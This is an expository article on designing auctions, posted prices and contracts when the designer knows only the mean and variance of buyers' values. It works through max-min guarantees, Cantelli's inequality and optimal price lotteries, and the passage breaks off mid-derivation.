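# Designing auctions and contracts when only the moments of the distributions are known

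## The problem of designing with partial knowledge of a distribution

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set rules for people who know something the designer does not. An auctioneer does not know how much a bidder would pay, and a firm cannot observe how hard its salespeople work. Textbook models assume the designer knows the full probability distribution of these unknowns, but real designers seldom do. They may know an average and perhaps a measure of spread, and a growing literature studies which rules they should choose with only that information.

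A seller has one licence to offer to one buyer. Past sales suggest that the most a buyer will pay, the buyer's *value*, averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30. Many markets fit that description. In one, half the buyers have a value of 70 and half have a value of 130. In another, 90% of buyers have a value of 110 and 10% have a value of 10. A price of 109 brings in an average of 54.5 in the first market and 98.1 in the second. A price of 69 brings in 69 in the first and 62.1 in the second. A seller who cannot tell these markets apart cannot compute the best price, but can see that 69 does reasonably well in both. *Parametric Digital Auctions* (Azar and Micali, 2012) studies sellers in this position, who know only the mean and variance of each buyer's value.

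An employer can face the same problem when designing a contract. Suppose a salesperson can coast, which brings in exactly 10,000 a month, or work hard, which brings in 30,000 on average at a personal cost worth 8,000. The employer knows these averages but not the distribution of sales under hard work. Suppose the employer offers a bonus of 20,000 for any month with sales above 40,000. If hard work brings in nothing half the time and 60,000 the other half, the expected bonus is 10,000, which is more than the cost, so the salesperson works hard. If hard work always brings in 30,000, it never earns the bonus, so the salesperson coasts. A commission of half of all sales makes hard work the better choice whatever the distribution, because the salesperson expects 7,000 from working hard (15,000 less the cost of 8,000) and 5,000 from coasting. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden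 and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) poses the general version of this problem, with any number of actions whose costs and average rewards the employer knows.

When the scatter suits the bonus, the bonus leaves the employer 20,000 a month and the commission only 15,000. But the employer's payoff under the commission depends only on the averages, so the employer is protected against everything else about the distribution. Much of the theory is about finding rules with that property.

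### Terms

The mean and standard deviation of a distribution carry the same information as its first two *moments*. The k-th moment of a random quantity is the average of its k-th power. The first moment is the mean, and the second moment minus the square of the mean is the variance.

A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines an allocation and payments from what people report or do. In the simplest mechanism, the *posted price*, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. Auctions are also mechanisms, and so are *contracts*, pay schemes that base payment on an outcome such as monthly sales because the payer cannot observe the action behind it.

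A mechanism is *truthful* if nobody can gain by misreporting their value, whatever the others report. A posted price is truthful because the buyer's report cannot change the price. An auction in which the winner pays their own bid is not, since a bidder with a value of 100 who expects the rivals to stop at 60 will bid a little over 60. Truthfulness is useful here because it lets the designer predict bids without guessing what bidders believe about one another, which leaves the distribution of values as the only unknown.

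The *ambiguity set* holds every distribution that fits what the designer knows, for instance every distribution of non-negative values with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. Fix a mechanism, run through the whole set, and note the lowest expected payoff. That number is the mechanism's *guarantee*. A mechanism is *max-min optimal* within a class if no other mechanism in the class has a higher guarantee. The designer's problem then fits on one line:

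$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \min_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_F\big[\text{payoff from } M\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of mechanisms open to the designer, $\mathcal{F}$ is the ambiguity set, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average when *F* is the true distribution. (If payoffs can approach the worst case without reaching it, an infimum replaces the minimum.) The seller's payoff is revenue. The employer's payoff is sales minus pay, and *F* is then a list of distributions, one per action, each with its known mean. The designer commits to *M* before the worst-case *F* is determined.

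The revenue a seller can guarantee depends heavily on what goes into the ambiguity set. In *Selling to the mean*, Kos and Messner (2015) proved that if the seller knows only the mean and values have no upper bound, no mechanism guarantees positive revenue. With a mean of 100, for example, the buyer might have a value of 1,000,000 with probability one in ten thousand and a value of 0 otherwise. Raising the top value while holding the mean fixed makes a sale as rare as one likes. Knowing the variance or an upper bound on values as well makes a positive guarantee possible.

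### The game against nature

Theorists interpret the minimum in the formula as the move of a fictional opponent, called *Nature*, who sees the mechanism and then picks the distribution in the ambiguity set that is worst for the designer. This interpretation is useful because it turns the design problem into a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and mathematicians know a lot about such games.

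In an example from Kos and Messner, the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 3/4. The seller can charge 1/3 or 1/2, and a buyer whose value equals the price does not buy. Nature can choose either of two distributions with this mean: the value is 1/3 with probability 3/8 and otherwise 1, or it is 1/2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 1. The seller's expected revenue is as follows.

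| | Values 1/3 or 1 | Values 1/2 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price 1/3 | 5/24 ≈ 0.208 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| Price 1/2 | 5/16 ≈ 0.313 | 1/4 = 0.250 |

A fixed price of 1/2 guarantees 0.25, and a fixed price of 1/3 only 0.208. In each case, the worst distribution puts as many buyers as possible exactly at the price, where they do not buy. Kos and Messner showed that the seller does better by tossing a coin between the two prices, which raises the worst case to 25/96, about 0.260. The worst-case distribution can depend on the odds but not on how the coin lands. The seller does better still by charging 1/3 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3, which gives expected revenue of 5/18, about 0.278, in both columns. A random take-it-or-leave-it price of this kind is called a *price lottery*.

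Now let nature mix as well, with weight 4/9 on the left-hand column and 5/9 on the right-hand one. The mixture still has mean 3/4, and against it either price earns 5/18. Neither side can gain by moving alone, which makes the pair a *saddle point*. Write *M\** for the seller's lottery, *F\** for nature's mixture and *U* for expected revenue. Then, for every *M* and *F* that the rules of the game allow,

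$$U(M^*, F) \;\ge\; U(M^*, F^*) \;\ge\; U(M, F^*)$$

The left inequality means that *M\** guarantees at least *U*(*M\**, *F\**). The right inequality means that no mechanism earns more than this if *F\** is the true distribution, so no mechanism can guarantee more. *M\** is therefore max-min optimal. Theorists often start by guessing such a pair because, although finding one may take ingenuity, they only need to check the two inequalities to verify it.

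The proof shows only that the lottery is best for a seller confined to the prices 1/3 and 1/2. It does not extend to other prices, because under nature's mixture the buyer has a value of 1 with probability 5/9, so a price just under 1 would earn nearly 5/9. A seller who can mix over more prices can guarantee more. Restricting nature to two distributions, however, does not change the guarantee. The lottery's expected revenue from a buyer with value *v* between 0 and 1 is at least (2/3)(*v* − 1/3). The average of this bound depends only on the mean of the distribution, as with the commission, and equals 5/18 when the mean is 3/4.

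Some problems have no saddle point. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studied an employer who knows only some of the actions open to a worker, and proved that in general no single worst set of actions exists. Whatever the full set is, an employer who knew it could earn more than the most they could guarantee without knowing it. Carroll therefore proved optimality without a saddle point, by taking an arbitrary contract and improving it into a linear one.

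### What "prior-independent" covers

Computer scientists who study auctions call a mechanism *prior-independent* if its designer used no knowledge of the distribution of values (the "prior"). Under the strict definition, the designer cannot use even the mean. Such mechanisms usually require other assumptions instead. Azar and Micali noted that several earlier prior-independent auctions come close to the best possible revenue only when the bidders' values are independent draws from one common distribution.

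Dütting and colleagues used "prior-independent" more loosely in the phrase "prior-independent parametric auctions", meaning designs that rely on the first two moments of the distribution and ignore the rest. The looser sense is the useful one in work on moments, because the designer there knows the moments and nothing else about the distribution.

The term *parametric* refers to a rule's inputs. Azar and Micali define a parametric auction as one that computes who wins and what they pay from the bids, the means and the standard deviations. The term *distributionally robust*, from operations research, refers to how the designer judges the rule, which is by its worst case over an ambiguity set. A posted price fits both descriptions if the seller computes it from a mean and a variance to maximise guaranteed revenue. An older branch of robust optimisation uses no probabilities and lets the values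 themselves range over an "uncertainty set".

### Three yardsticks

The guarantee is an amount of money. A designer may prefer to compare a mechanism's revenue with the full-knowledge revenue, which is what the designer could have earned by knowing the distribution. The *robust approximation ratio* is the worst-case ratio of the full-knowledge revenue to the mechanism's revenue, where 1 is perfect and larger is worse. (Azar and Micali use the inverse and call it the competitive ratio.) *Regret* is the full-knowledge revenue minus the mechanism's revenue, and the designer wants the largest possible regret to be small.

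These criteria can lead to completely different choices. Suppose a seller must choose among three mechanisms without knowing whether the market is poor or rich. With full knowledge, the seller would earn 10 in the poor market and 100 in the rich one.

| Mechanism | Revenue, poor market | Revenue, rich market | Guarantee | Worst ratio | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 80 |
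| B | 5 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| C | 2 | 90 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A has the best guarantee, B the best ratio and C the smallest regret. A seller who maximises the guarantee protects revenue in the poor market but forgoes most of the revenue available in the rich one. A seller who minimises regret does roughly the reverse.

The ratio is especially useful when every mechanism does equally badly in the worst case. Carroll's (2018) survey, *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, cites a 1978 contracting model by Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro in which the surplus to be shared can be arbitrarily small. No contract can guarantee any profit in that model, so comparing guarantees is useless, but the ratio still identifies a best contract, which gives the worker half the output. Carroll thinks the right criterion is whichever one yields an insight, and that this varies with the application. It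 is hard to see a principled argument that would settle the choice for every seller.

### Where the approach comes from

The max-min rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In Wald's model, a decision maker picks an action *a*, the world is in an unknown state *s*, and the payoff is *f*(*a*, *s*). The rule is to take the action whose lowest payoff over all states is highest. In a 1950 book, Wald defended the rule as reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

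Herbert Scarf brought moments into the picture in 1958, with a problem about inventory. A shop must order stock before it learns the demand, and knows only the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of that demand. Write *u* for the profit the shop loses on each unit it runs short and *o* for its loss on each unit it fails to sell. Scarf's order quantity, for a product worth stocking at all, is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{u}{o}} - \sqrt{\frac{o}{u}}\right)$$

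If the two losses are equal, the shop orders the mean. If running short costs four times as much as overstocking, and demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the shop orders 115. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) gave a short proof that the rule is optimal and extended the rule to fixed ordering costs, random yields and several products.

In the 1980s the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theorists assumed too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. Economists now speak of a "Wilson doctrine". According to Wolitzky, they usually read it as a call for mechanisms that perform well in a wide range of environments. Azar and Micali invoked it when they assumed that the seller knows only two moments of the distribution instead of the full distribution. The attribution to Wilson is shaky, however. His point about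 common knowledge is logically separate from a demand for rules that don't depend on fine details of the environment, and Carroll reports in a survey that Wilson agrees with the doctrine in spirit but is surprised to receive credit for it.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) considered whether a rational person could choose by the worst case. They began with a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People are typically indifferent between the colours within each urn, but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies a probability of one half for each, which would make urn B as good as urn A. These choices can be explained if people consider a set of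 probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler found the conditions on preferences that are equivalent to this behaviour. Most are standard: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for acts that are better in every state. The first distinctive condition, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. The second, *certainty-independence*, requires that a preference between two bets stay the same when the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure prospect. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from the person's preferences, whereas a seller who knows the moments gets it from the data.

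### The objection to planning for the worst

The axioms make worst-case reasoning coherent, but not necessarily sensible. *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) illustrates the main objection with two mechanisms. One yields 1 in every environment. The other yields 2 in every environment except one, where it yields 0. A designer who maximises the guarantee must choose the first, even if the exceptional environment is unlike any in which the mechanism will be used. The same problem arises when only moments are known. In the worst distribution for the fixed price of 1/2, unlike in real markets, half of all buyers have a value of exactly 1/2 and are just unwilling to pay, as if they had chosen their values after learning the price.

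The usual reply is that the designer should check whether the worst case is plausible before trusting the answer. If it is, the guarantee deserves weight. Otherwise, the designer evidently knows something that the ambiguity set leaves out, and should shrink the set to exclude that case and solve the problem again. Brooks and Du recommend both steps, and regard maximising the guarantee as a heuristic for discovering good designs. This seems right, though it relies partly on the designer's judgement, which the worst-case criterion was meant to avoid.

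A related objection is that hardly anyone maximises a worst case. Carroll replies in a survey that hardly anyone has a complete prior and maximises expected utility either, and that a guarantee can be read as a mathematical property of a mechanism instead of a description of how someone thinks. On that reading, the revenue a price guarantees can be useful even to a seller who isn't pessimistic.

The survey also reports a sharper criticism from Tilman Börgers, that some max-min optimal mechanisms are weakly dominated, meaning that another mechanism never does worse and sometimes does better. A designer can switch to the better mechanism without weakening the guarantee.

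## How the worst distribution is found

A mechanism's guarantee is its payoff against nature's best reply, so computing it means holding the mechanism fixed and solving nature's problem. Let *π*(*v*) be the designer's payoff when the buyer's value is *v*. With a posted price *p*, for instance, *π*(*v*) is *p* for values above *p* and 0 for all others. Suppose the designer knows the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*. Nature picks values *v*ᵢ and gives each a probability *w*ᵢ, so as to

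$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i\,\pi(v_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad \sum_i w_i v_i = \mu, \quad \sum_i w_i v_i^2 = \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

For a continuous distribution, integrals replace the sums. No probability multiplies another, so the objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities. The problem is therefore a *linear programme*, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem. It is unusual in having only three equations but infinitely many unknowns, because every possible value has its own probability.

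Finding the worst distribution with the known moments is a *moment problem*, a type of problem much older than mechanism design. According to *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999), Pafnuty Chebyshev posed a version of it in 1874, and his student Andrey Markov solved it ten years later.

### Why a few points are enough

With so few equations, nature can concentrate almost any distribution on fewer values and still satisfy them. Suppose the value is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the buyer buys only when the value exceeds the price, the good sells 70% of the time at a price of 1. Now take 10 percentage points from the value 0 and 30 from the value 2, and add 30 to the value 1 and 10 to the value 3. The mean and variance stay the same, but only the values 1 and 3 remain, and the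 good sells half the time at the same price.

Such a shift exists whenever the points outnumber the equations. The reverse shift also preserves the moments, and since the expected payoff is linear, at least one of the two directions does not raise it. Nature can move in that direction until some probability reaches zero, then repeat the process until the points no longer outnumber the equations. With *d* known moments there are *d* + 1 equations, including the one that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a worst case needs at most *d* + 1 points. That means three points if the designer knows the mean and variance, and two if the designer knows only the mean, like an employer who knows only the average reward from each action.

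Older results, which Bertsimas and Popescu cite, gave a bound of *d* + 2 points. Henrion, Kružík and Weis (2026), in *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem*, proved the sharper count for any payoff with a lower bound, as long as the set of allowed distributions is convex and includes every distribution concentrated on a single value. Requiring values to have a smooth density violates that condition. For a posted price this hardly matters, because a smooth distribution can be concentrated arbitrarily tightly around the same few points.

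The count limits how many points nature needs, but nature may use more. In Kos and Messner's game with prices of 1/3 and 1/2, the seller knew only the mean, yet nature's mixture put weight on three values. Two values would have hurt the seller just as much against the seller's best lottery. Without the third, though, the seller could have gained by switching to one of the two prices.

### A floor built from the moments

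Trying out distributions can only show that the guarantee is no higher than some number. To prove that it is no lower, one needs an argument that covers the whole ambiguity set at once. Take a quadratic *q*(*v*) = *a* + *bv* + *cv*² that lies on or below the payoff *π*(*v*) at every possible value. Then, for every distribution in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(v)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q(v)] \;=\; a + b\mu + c(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

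The right-hand side contains only numbers that the designer knows, and it is the same for every distribution with this mean and variance. It is therefore a lower bound on the mechanism's expected payoff. The *dual* problem is to find the quadratic that gives the highest lower bound. If the designer knows the first *d* moments, the polynomial can have degree *d*. A higher power would add a moment that the designer does not know.

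The highest floor normally equals the lowest payoff under any distribution with the known moments. Bertsimas and Popescu credit this result, called *strong duality*, to Keiiti Isii and Samuel Karlin, who found it independently in 1960. It requires that any slightly different moments would also fit some distribution. A standard deviation of zero fails this condition, but then only one distribution fits, so no search is needed.

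Duality also shows that a worst distribution that meets the floor must put all its weight where the polynomial *q*(*v*) touches the payoff *π*(*v*). Under such a distribution the gap between *π*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) averages zero, and since the gap is never negative, it must be zero wherever there is probability. In the game with two prices, the floor was the line (2/3)(*v* − 1/3), which touches the lottery's expected revenue at 1/3, 1/2 and 1, the three values in nature's mixture.

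This turns the designer's problem from a maximum over mechanisms of a minimum over distributions into a single maximisation over mechanisms and polynomials together. It also suggests using mechanisms whose payoff is itself a polynomial of the right degree, as the employer's share of sales is under a commission. The expected payoff is then the same under every distribution with the known moments. Kos and Messner construct their optimal price lottery so that its revenue is such a polynomial over a range of values.

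### One case in full

Suppose the buyer's value has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the price is 1, and the buyer buys only if the value exceeds the price. The seller then earns 1 if the value is above 1 and 0 otherwise, so expected revenue equals the probability of a sale.

As in the game with two prices, the worst distribution puts as many buyers as possible exactly at the price, which is 1 here. Some buyers must then have values above 2 to keep the mean at 2. Suppose these all have the same value *s*. The variance of a distribution on two points is the product of their distances from the mean, so (2 − 1)(*s* − 2) must equal 1, and *s* is 3. A mean of 2 then requires half the weight at 1 and half at 3, so the item sells half the time.

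The floor has to touch the payoff at those two points, which suggests a parabola that peaks at height 1 above *v* = 3 and passes through 0 at *v* = 1:

$$q(v) = 1 - \frac{(v-3)^2}{4}$$

The parabola *q*(*v*) = 1 − (*v* − 3)²/4 never exceeds 1, so it lies on or below the payoff wherever the buyer buys. At values of 1 or less, *v* is at least 2 away from 3, so *q*(*v*) is at most 0. The parabola therefore lies on or below the payoff everywhere, and its expectation is a lower bound on the probability of a sale. The average of (*v* − 3)² is the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and 3, or 1 + 1 = 2, so the expectation of *q* is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. The probability of a sale is at least 1/2 for every distribution with these moments, and the two-point distribution attains this bound.

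The rule for ties affects only whether nature can reach the worst case. If buyers accept a price equal to their value, nature can move the lower group to 0.99 and the upper group to about 2.99, which gives a sale 50.5% of the time. Nature can get arbitrarily close to 50% but cannot reach it. To give nature a best reply, Kos and Messner assume that indifferent buyers refuse, and they note that this does not change the seller's guarantee.

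### Cantelli's inequality

The same steps work for any price below the mean. Write the price as *μ* − *kσ*, where *k* > 0 counts the standard deviations between the price and the mean. Nature puts one group of buyers at the price and the other at *μ* + *σ*/*k*, and the parabola peaks above the second group:

$$q(v) = 1 - \left(\frac{v - \mu - \sigma/k}{k\sigma + \sigma/k}\right)^2$$

The average of the squared numerator is *σ*² + *σ*²/*k*², and the squared denominator is *σ*²(*k* + 1/*k*)². Their ratio simplifies to 1/(1 + *k*²), which gives

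$$\Pr(v > \mu - k\sigma) \;\ge\; \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

This is *Cantelli's inequality*, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. Equality holds when a share 1/(1 + *k*²) of buyers has a value equal to the price and the rest have a value of *μ* + *σ*/*k*. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of at least *kσ* in either direction to 1/*k*². In the example, where *k* is 1, that limit is 1, so it does not guarantee any sales.

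Azar and Micali multiply the bound by the price to get the revenue that a posted price guarantees, and find the best fixed price by maximising this revenue over *k*. For the licence seller with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, a price of 69 guarantees a sale only 51.6% of the time, and so revenue of 35.6. The same price brought in 69 when half the buyers had a value of 70 and half had 130. The worst distribution differs from that one only in that the first group's value is lower by 1, which makes it equal to the price, and in small adjustments elsewhere.

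A price at or above the mean guarantees no revenue, even when the variance is known. Azar and Micali prove this with a distribution that puts nearly all buyers just below the mean and a few far above it. With mean 2 and standard deviation 1, for example, about 99% of buyers can have a value of 1.9 and about 1% a value of 12. Raising the upper group's value while keeping the mean and variance fixed makes that group smaller, so expected revenue can be arbitrarily close to zero.

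Sellers may be more confident of an upper limit on the standard deviation than of its exact value. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (Giannakopoulos, Poças and Tsigonias-Dimitriadis, 2019) assumes that the seller knows the mean but only an upper limit on the standard deviation. Cantelli's bound still holds when the upper limit is used in place of the exact value, because its parabola has a negative coefficient on *v*², so a smaller variance can only raise the lower bound.

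Two-point markets are implausible, and van Eekelen (2024), in *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations*, suggests ruling them out with assumptions about the distribution's shape. Assuming symmetry doesn't improve the guarantee in the example, because the two-point distribution with half of buyers at 1 and half at 3 is already symmetric. Requiring a single peak raises the guaranteed probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The worst case then has a third of buyers at exactly 1 and the rest spread evenly between 1 and 4.

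Knowing the third moment helps the seller only sometimes. In the example's worst case, the cube of the value averages 14, and the guarantee would rise only if the true average were lower. If it is higher, a tiny probability of an enormous value can make up the difference while barely changing the mean and variance, so the guarantee stays at 1/2.

With many moments, guessing where the polynomial touches the payoff becomes impractical. Bertsimas and Popescu showed that a computer can efficiently find the best bound on a probability for a single unknown value, whatever the number of moments. With several unknown values, such as one for each good, the general problem is NP-hard if the values cannot be negative and the designer knows their first two moments, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP.

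### When the mean is all the seller knows

With only one known moment, the floor must be a straight line, *a* + *bv*. A fixed price never earns more than the price, however high the buyer's value. If values have no upper limit, a rising line must eventually exceed that revenue, so *b* cannot be positive. A buyer with a value of 0 pays nothing, so *a* cannot be positive either. The best floor is therefore zero. A parabola avoids this problem because it can rise over the likely values and bend down again before it crosses the revenue.

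Price lotteries do no better, as an example from Kos and Messner shows. If the buyer's value is *θ* with probability *μ*/*θ* and 0 otherwise, expected revenue is at most *μ*/*θ* times the lottery's average price. If that average is finite, revenue shrinks towards zero as *θ* grows. A more precise estimate of the mean does not help either.

The variance of nature's distribution, *μ*(*θ* − *μ*), grows with *θ*, so a limit on the variance blocks the construction. A cap on values also blocks it. With a cap *C* and a price *p* below the mean, the line (*v* − *p*)/(*C* − *p*) is 0 at the price and 1 at the cap, and it never exceeds the sale indicator for values up to the cap. The probability of a sale is therefore at least (*μ* − *p*)/(*C* − *p*), and nature attains this bound by placing buyers only at the price and at the cap. A cap far above any realistic value guarantees little. If the mean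 is 100 and the price is 50, a cap of 200 guarantees a sale a third of the time, but a cap of 1,000 guarantees one only about 5% of the time.

Other measures of spread also restore a guarantee. Van Eekelen considers the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. If this deviation is 1, the mean is 2 and the price is 1, the function 1 − max(2 − *v*, 0) lies on or below the sale indicator. Shortfalls below the mean make up half of the average distance, so their expected value is 1/2 and the floor is again 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

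A seller who knows both a cap and the variance may do better than with either alone. With mean 2, standard deviation 1 and price 1, a cap of 3 or more changes nothing, because the worst distribution has no values above 3. With a cap of 2.8, the worst distribution has values 0, 1 and 2.8, with probabilities 1/14, 1/3 and 25/42. The floor is now *v*(*v* − 1)/5.04, and the guaranteed probability of a sale rises to 25/42, about 0.595. This parabola opens upward, so a smaller variance would lower the guarantee. A seller who knew only that the standard deviation was at most 1 would therefore be guaranteed just 0.556, the same as with the mean and the cap alone. With a cap of 2.5, only one distribution fits the mean, variance and cap. It has a fifth of buyers at 0 and the rest at 2.5, so the probability of a sale is 80%.

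## Selling one item to one buyer

Cantelli's inequality gives the lowest possible chance of a sale at each price below the mean. A seller who knows the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* can therefore calculate the expected revenue that each fixed price guarantees and choose the best price. Drawing the price at random can guarantee much more. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the guarantee rises from 0.50 to 0.82.

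### The best fixed price

A price of *μ* − *kσ*, with *k* > 0, guarantees revenue of

$$(\mu - k\sigma)\,\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

Raising *k* lowers the price and makes a sale more certain. At the best *k*, the proportional loss in price from a small increase equals the proportional gain in the probability of a sale:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu - k\sigma} \;=\; \frac{2}{k} - \frac{2k}{1+k^2} \;=\; \frac{2}{k(1+k^2)}$$

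Azar and Micali rearranged this condition into a cubic equation:

$$k^3 + 3k = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma}$$

The left-hand side increases with *k*, so the equation has exactly one solution. At this solution, the price is ½*σk*(1 + *k*²). Multiplying the price by the guaranteed probability of a sale, *k*²/(1 + *k*²), gives a guaranteed expected revenue of ½*σk*³, more than any other fixed price guarantees.

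With mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the equation is *k*³ + 3*k* = 4, so *k* is 1. The best fixed price is 1, which guarantees 0.50. For the licence seller, whose buyer's value has mean 100 and standard deviation 30, *k* is about 1.37. The best price is 59, which guarantees 38.4, while the price of 69 considered earlier guarantees 35.6.

The best price is the mean multiplied by (1 + *k*²)/(3 + *k*²). When the standard deviation is tiny, *k* is large and the seller charges almost the mean. As the standard deviation grows, the price falls towards a third of the mean.

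Azar and Micali actually studied a seller with unlimited copies of a good, such as software, and many buyers. The seller never has to choose between buyers, so revenue is the sum of what each one pays. The seller can therefore apply the formula to each buyer separately, even if the buyers' values are correlated.

Kos and Messner solved the parallel problem for a seller who knows the mean and a cap *C* on values, but not the variance. A price *p* below the mean then sells with probability at least (*μ* − *p*)/(*C* − *p*), which gives

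$$\text{best price} = C - \sqrt{C(C-\mu)}, \qquad \text{guarantee} = \left(\sqrt{C} - \sqrt{C-\mu}\right)^2$$

If the mean is 3/4 and the cap is 1, the best price is 1/2 and the guarantee is 1/4. A looser cap lowers the guarantee, which is only about 0.015 with the same mean and a cap of 10.

### Why a random price does better

Against a fixed price of 1/2, nature can give half of all buyers a value of exactly 1/2, so that they refuse to buy. Kos and Messner's coin toss between prices of 1/3 and 1/2 makes this less effective, because those buyers now buy when the price is 1/3. Nature does better by lowering these buyers' value to 1/3, so that they refuse both prices. But the mean must stay at 3/4, so the lower the group's value, the smaller the group must be. At most 3/8 of buyers can have a value of 1/3, so the coin toss guarantees 25/96, slightly more than the fixed price's 1/4.

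The seller can raise the guarantee further by choosing better probabilities and randomizing over more prices, and needs no mechanism other than such a price lottery. In any truthful mechanism for one buyer, the probability of getting the item cannot fall as the buyer's value rises, so it can be used as the cumulative distribution of a random price. The resulting lottery earns at least as much as the original mechanism.

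Randomising the price does not always help. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, considers a seller who knows only that values lie between 1 and some higher number. Whatever the seller does, the worst case is that every buyer has a value of 1. The seller can then earn at most 1, and a fixed price of 1 earns exactly that. Randomising helps only when the worst distribution changes with the price. It does change when the mean is known, because high values must balance low ones to keep the mean fixed.

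### The best lottery with a known mean and a cap

Kos and Messner found the best lottery by constructing a saddle point. They started with nature's side. Suppose the seller mixes over all prices from some lowest price *L* up to the cap *C*. The seller will be content to do so only if every one of these prices earns the same revenue. Call that revenue *R*. Then *p* × Pr(*v* > *p*) = *R* for every price *p* in the range, so

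$$\Pr(v > p) = \frac{R}{p}$$

Values below *L* would not lower the seller's revenue any further, since a buyer at *L* already refuses every price in the range. The worst-case distribution therefore has no values below *L*, so everyone buys at a price just under *L*, and *R* must equal *L*. At the upper end, a share *L*/*C* of buyers has a value of exactly *C*. Economists call this an *equal-revenue distribution*.

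The mean then determines *L*. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve Pr(*v* > *p*). That curve has height 1 up to *L* and height *L*/*p* from there to the cap, so

$$L\left(1 + \ln\frac{C}{L}\right) = \mu$$

With a mean of 3/4 and a cap of 1, *L* is about 0.382. If the buyer's value follows this distribution, the seller can't earn more than *L* on average with any price or lottery.

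It remains to find a lottery that guarantees this much. Let *h*(*x*) be the density of the random price. A buyer with value *v* pays the price *x* whenever *x* is below *v*, so the expected payment is

$$T(v) = \int_L^v x\,h(x)\,dx$$

The slope of this payment curve at *v* is *v* × *h*(*v*). The seller knows only the mean, so the payment should be a straight line in *v*, and a line of slope *a* requires

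$$h(x) = \frac{a}{x}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{\ln(C/L)}$$

The second equation makes the probabilities add up to 1. The payment is now *a*(*v* − *L*) for values above *L* and zero for lower ones, where the line would be negative. The line is a floor in the sense of the previous section, and its expectation is *a*(*μ* − *L*), which equals *L* by the equation for *L*. So the lottery guarantees an expected payment of *L*, the most the seller can earn against nature's distribution, and the two form a saddle point.

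In the example, *a* is about 1.04, so the seller's payoff is 1.04 × (0.75 − 0.382), or about 0.382, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed price. (The working paper by Kos and Messner gives the payoff as *aμ*, leaving out the constant −*aL*. That would be 0.78 here, but no seller can earn more than the buyer's average value of 0.75.) The random price averages 0.64, and the seller usually charges more than the best fixed price of 1/2. The occasional low prices protect the seller if many buyers have low values.

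Kos and Messner measured how much a seller loses by using a fixed price instead of a lottery. With a mean of 3/4 and a cap of 1, the loss is 35% of the lottery's guarantee. The loss disappears as the mean approaches the cap, since all values must then be close to the cap, and approaches 100% as the mean goes to zero. With a mean of 0.1, the lottery guarantees 0.0204 and the best fixed price guarantees 0.0026, about an eighth as much.

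They also proved that no other lottery has the same guarantee. Börgers's complaint that some max-min optimal mechanisms are weakly dominated therefore does not apply to this problem. A mechanism that never did worse than this lottery would have at least as high a guarantee, so it would have to be the same lottery.

Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Selling Mechanisms*, independently found the same solution and pointed out that the payment has the shape of a call option, since it is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. They connect this to an interpretation of the model that they credit to Gabriel Carroll. Suppose everyone knows that the buyer currently expects the item to be worth 3/4, but the buyer may learn more before deciding, and the seller does not know what the buyer will learn. Learning spreads out the buyer's possible valuations but leaves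 their average at 3/4, so the seller faces exactly the ambiguity set with a known mean. Because the payment curve bends upwards, extra spread can never lower the average payment, so the seller never expects to earn less from a buyer who may learn more than from one who learns nothing.

### The best lottery with a known mean and variance

A seller who knows the variance but no cap can follow the same steps. Nature again makes every price in a range earn the same, so Pr(*v* > *p*) is *L*/*p* between *L* and some highest price *H*. No cap fixes *H*, but the second moment supplies another equation:

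$$L\left(1 + \ln\frac{H}{L}\right) = \mu, \qquad L\,(2H - L) = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

For mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the solution is *L* ≈ 0.820 and *H* ≈ 3.460. These values satisfy both equations, since 0.820 × (1 + 1.440) is 2.00 and 0.820 × (6.920 − 0.820) is 5.00. In nature's distribution, 24% of buyers have a value of 3.46 and the rest have values between 0.82 and 3.46.

This time the seller knows two moments, so the payment curve can be a parabola. Its slope is *a* + *bx*. Dividing by *x* gives the density of the random price:

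$$h(x) = \frac{a}{x} + b \qquad \text{for } L \le x \le H$$

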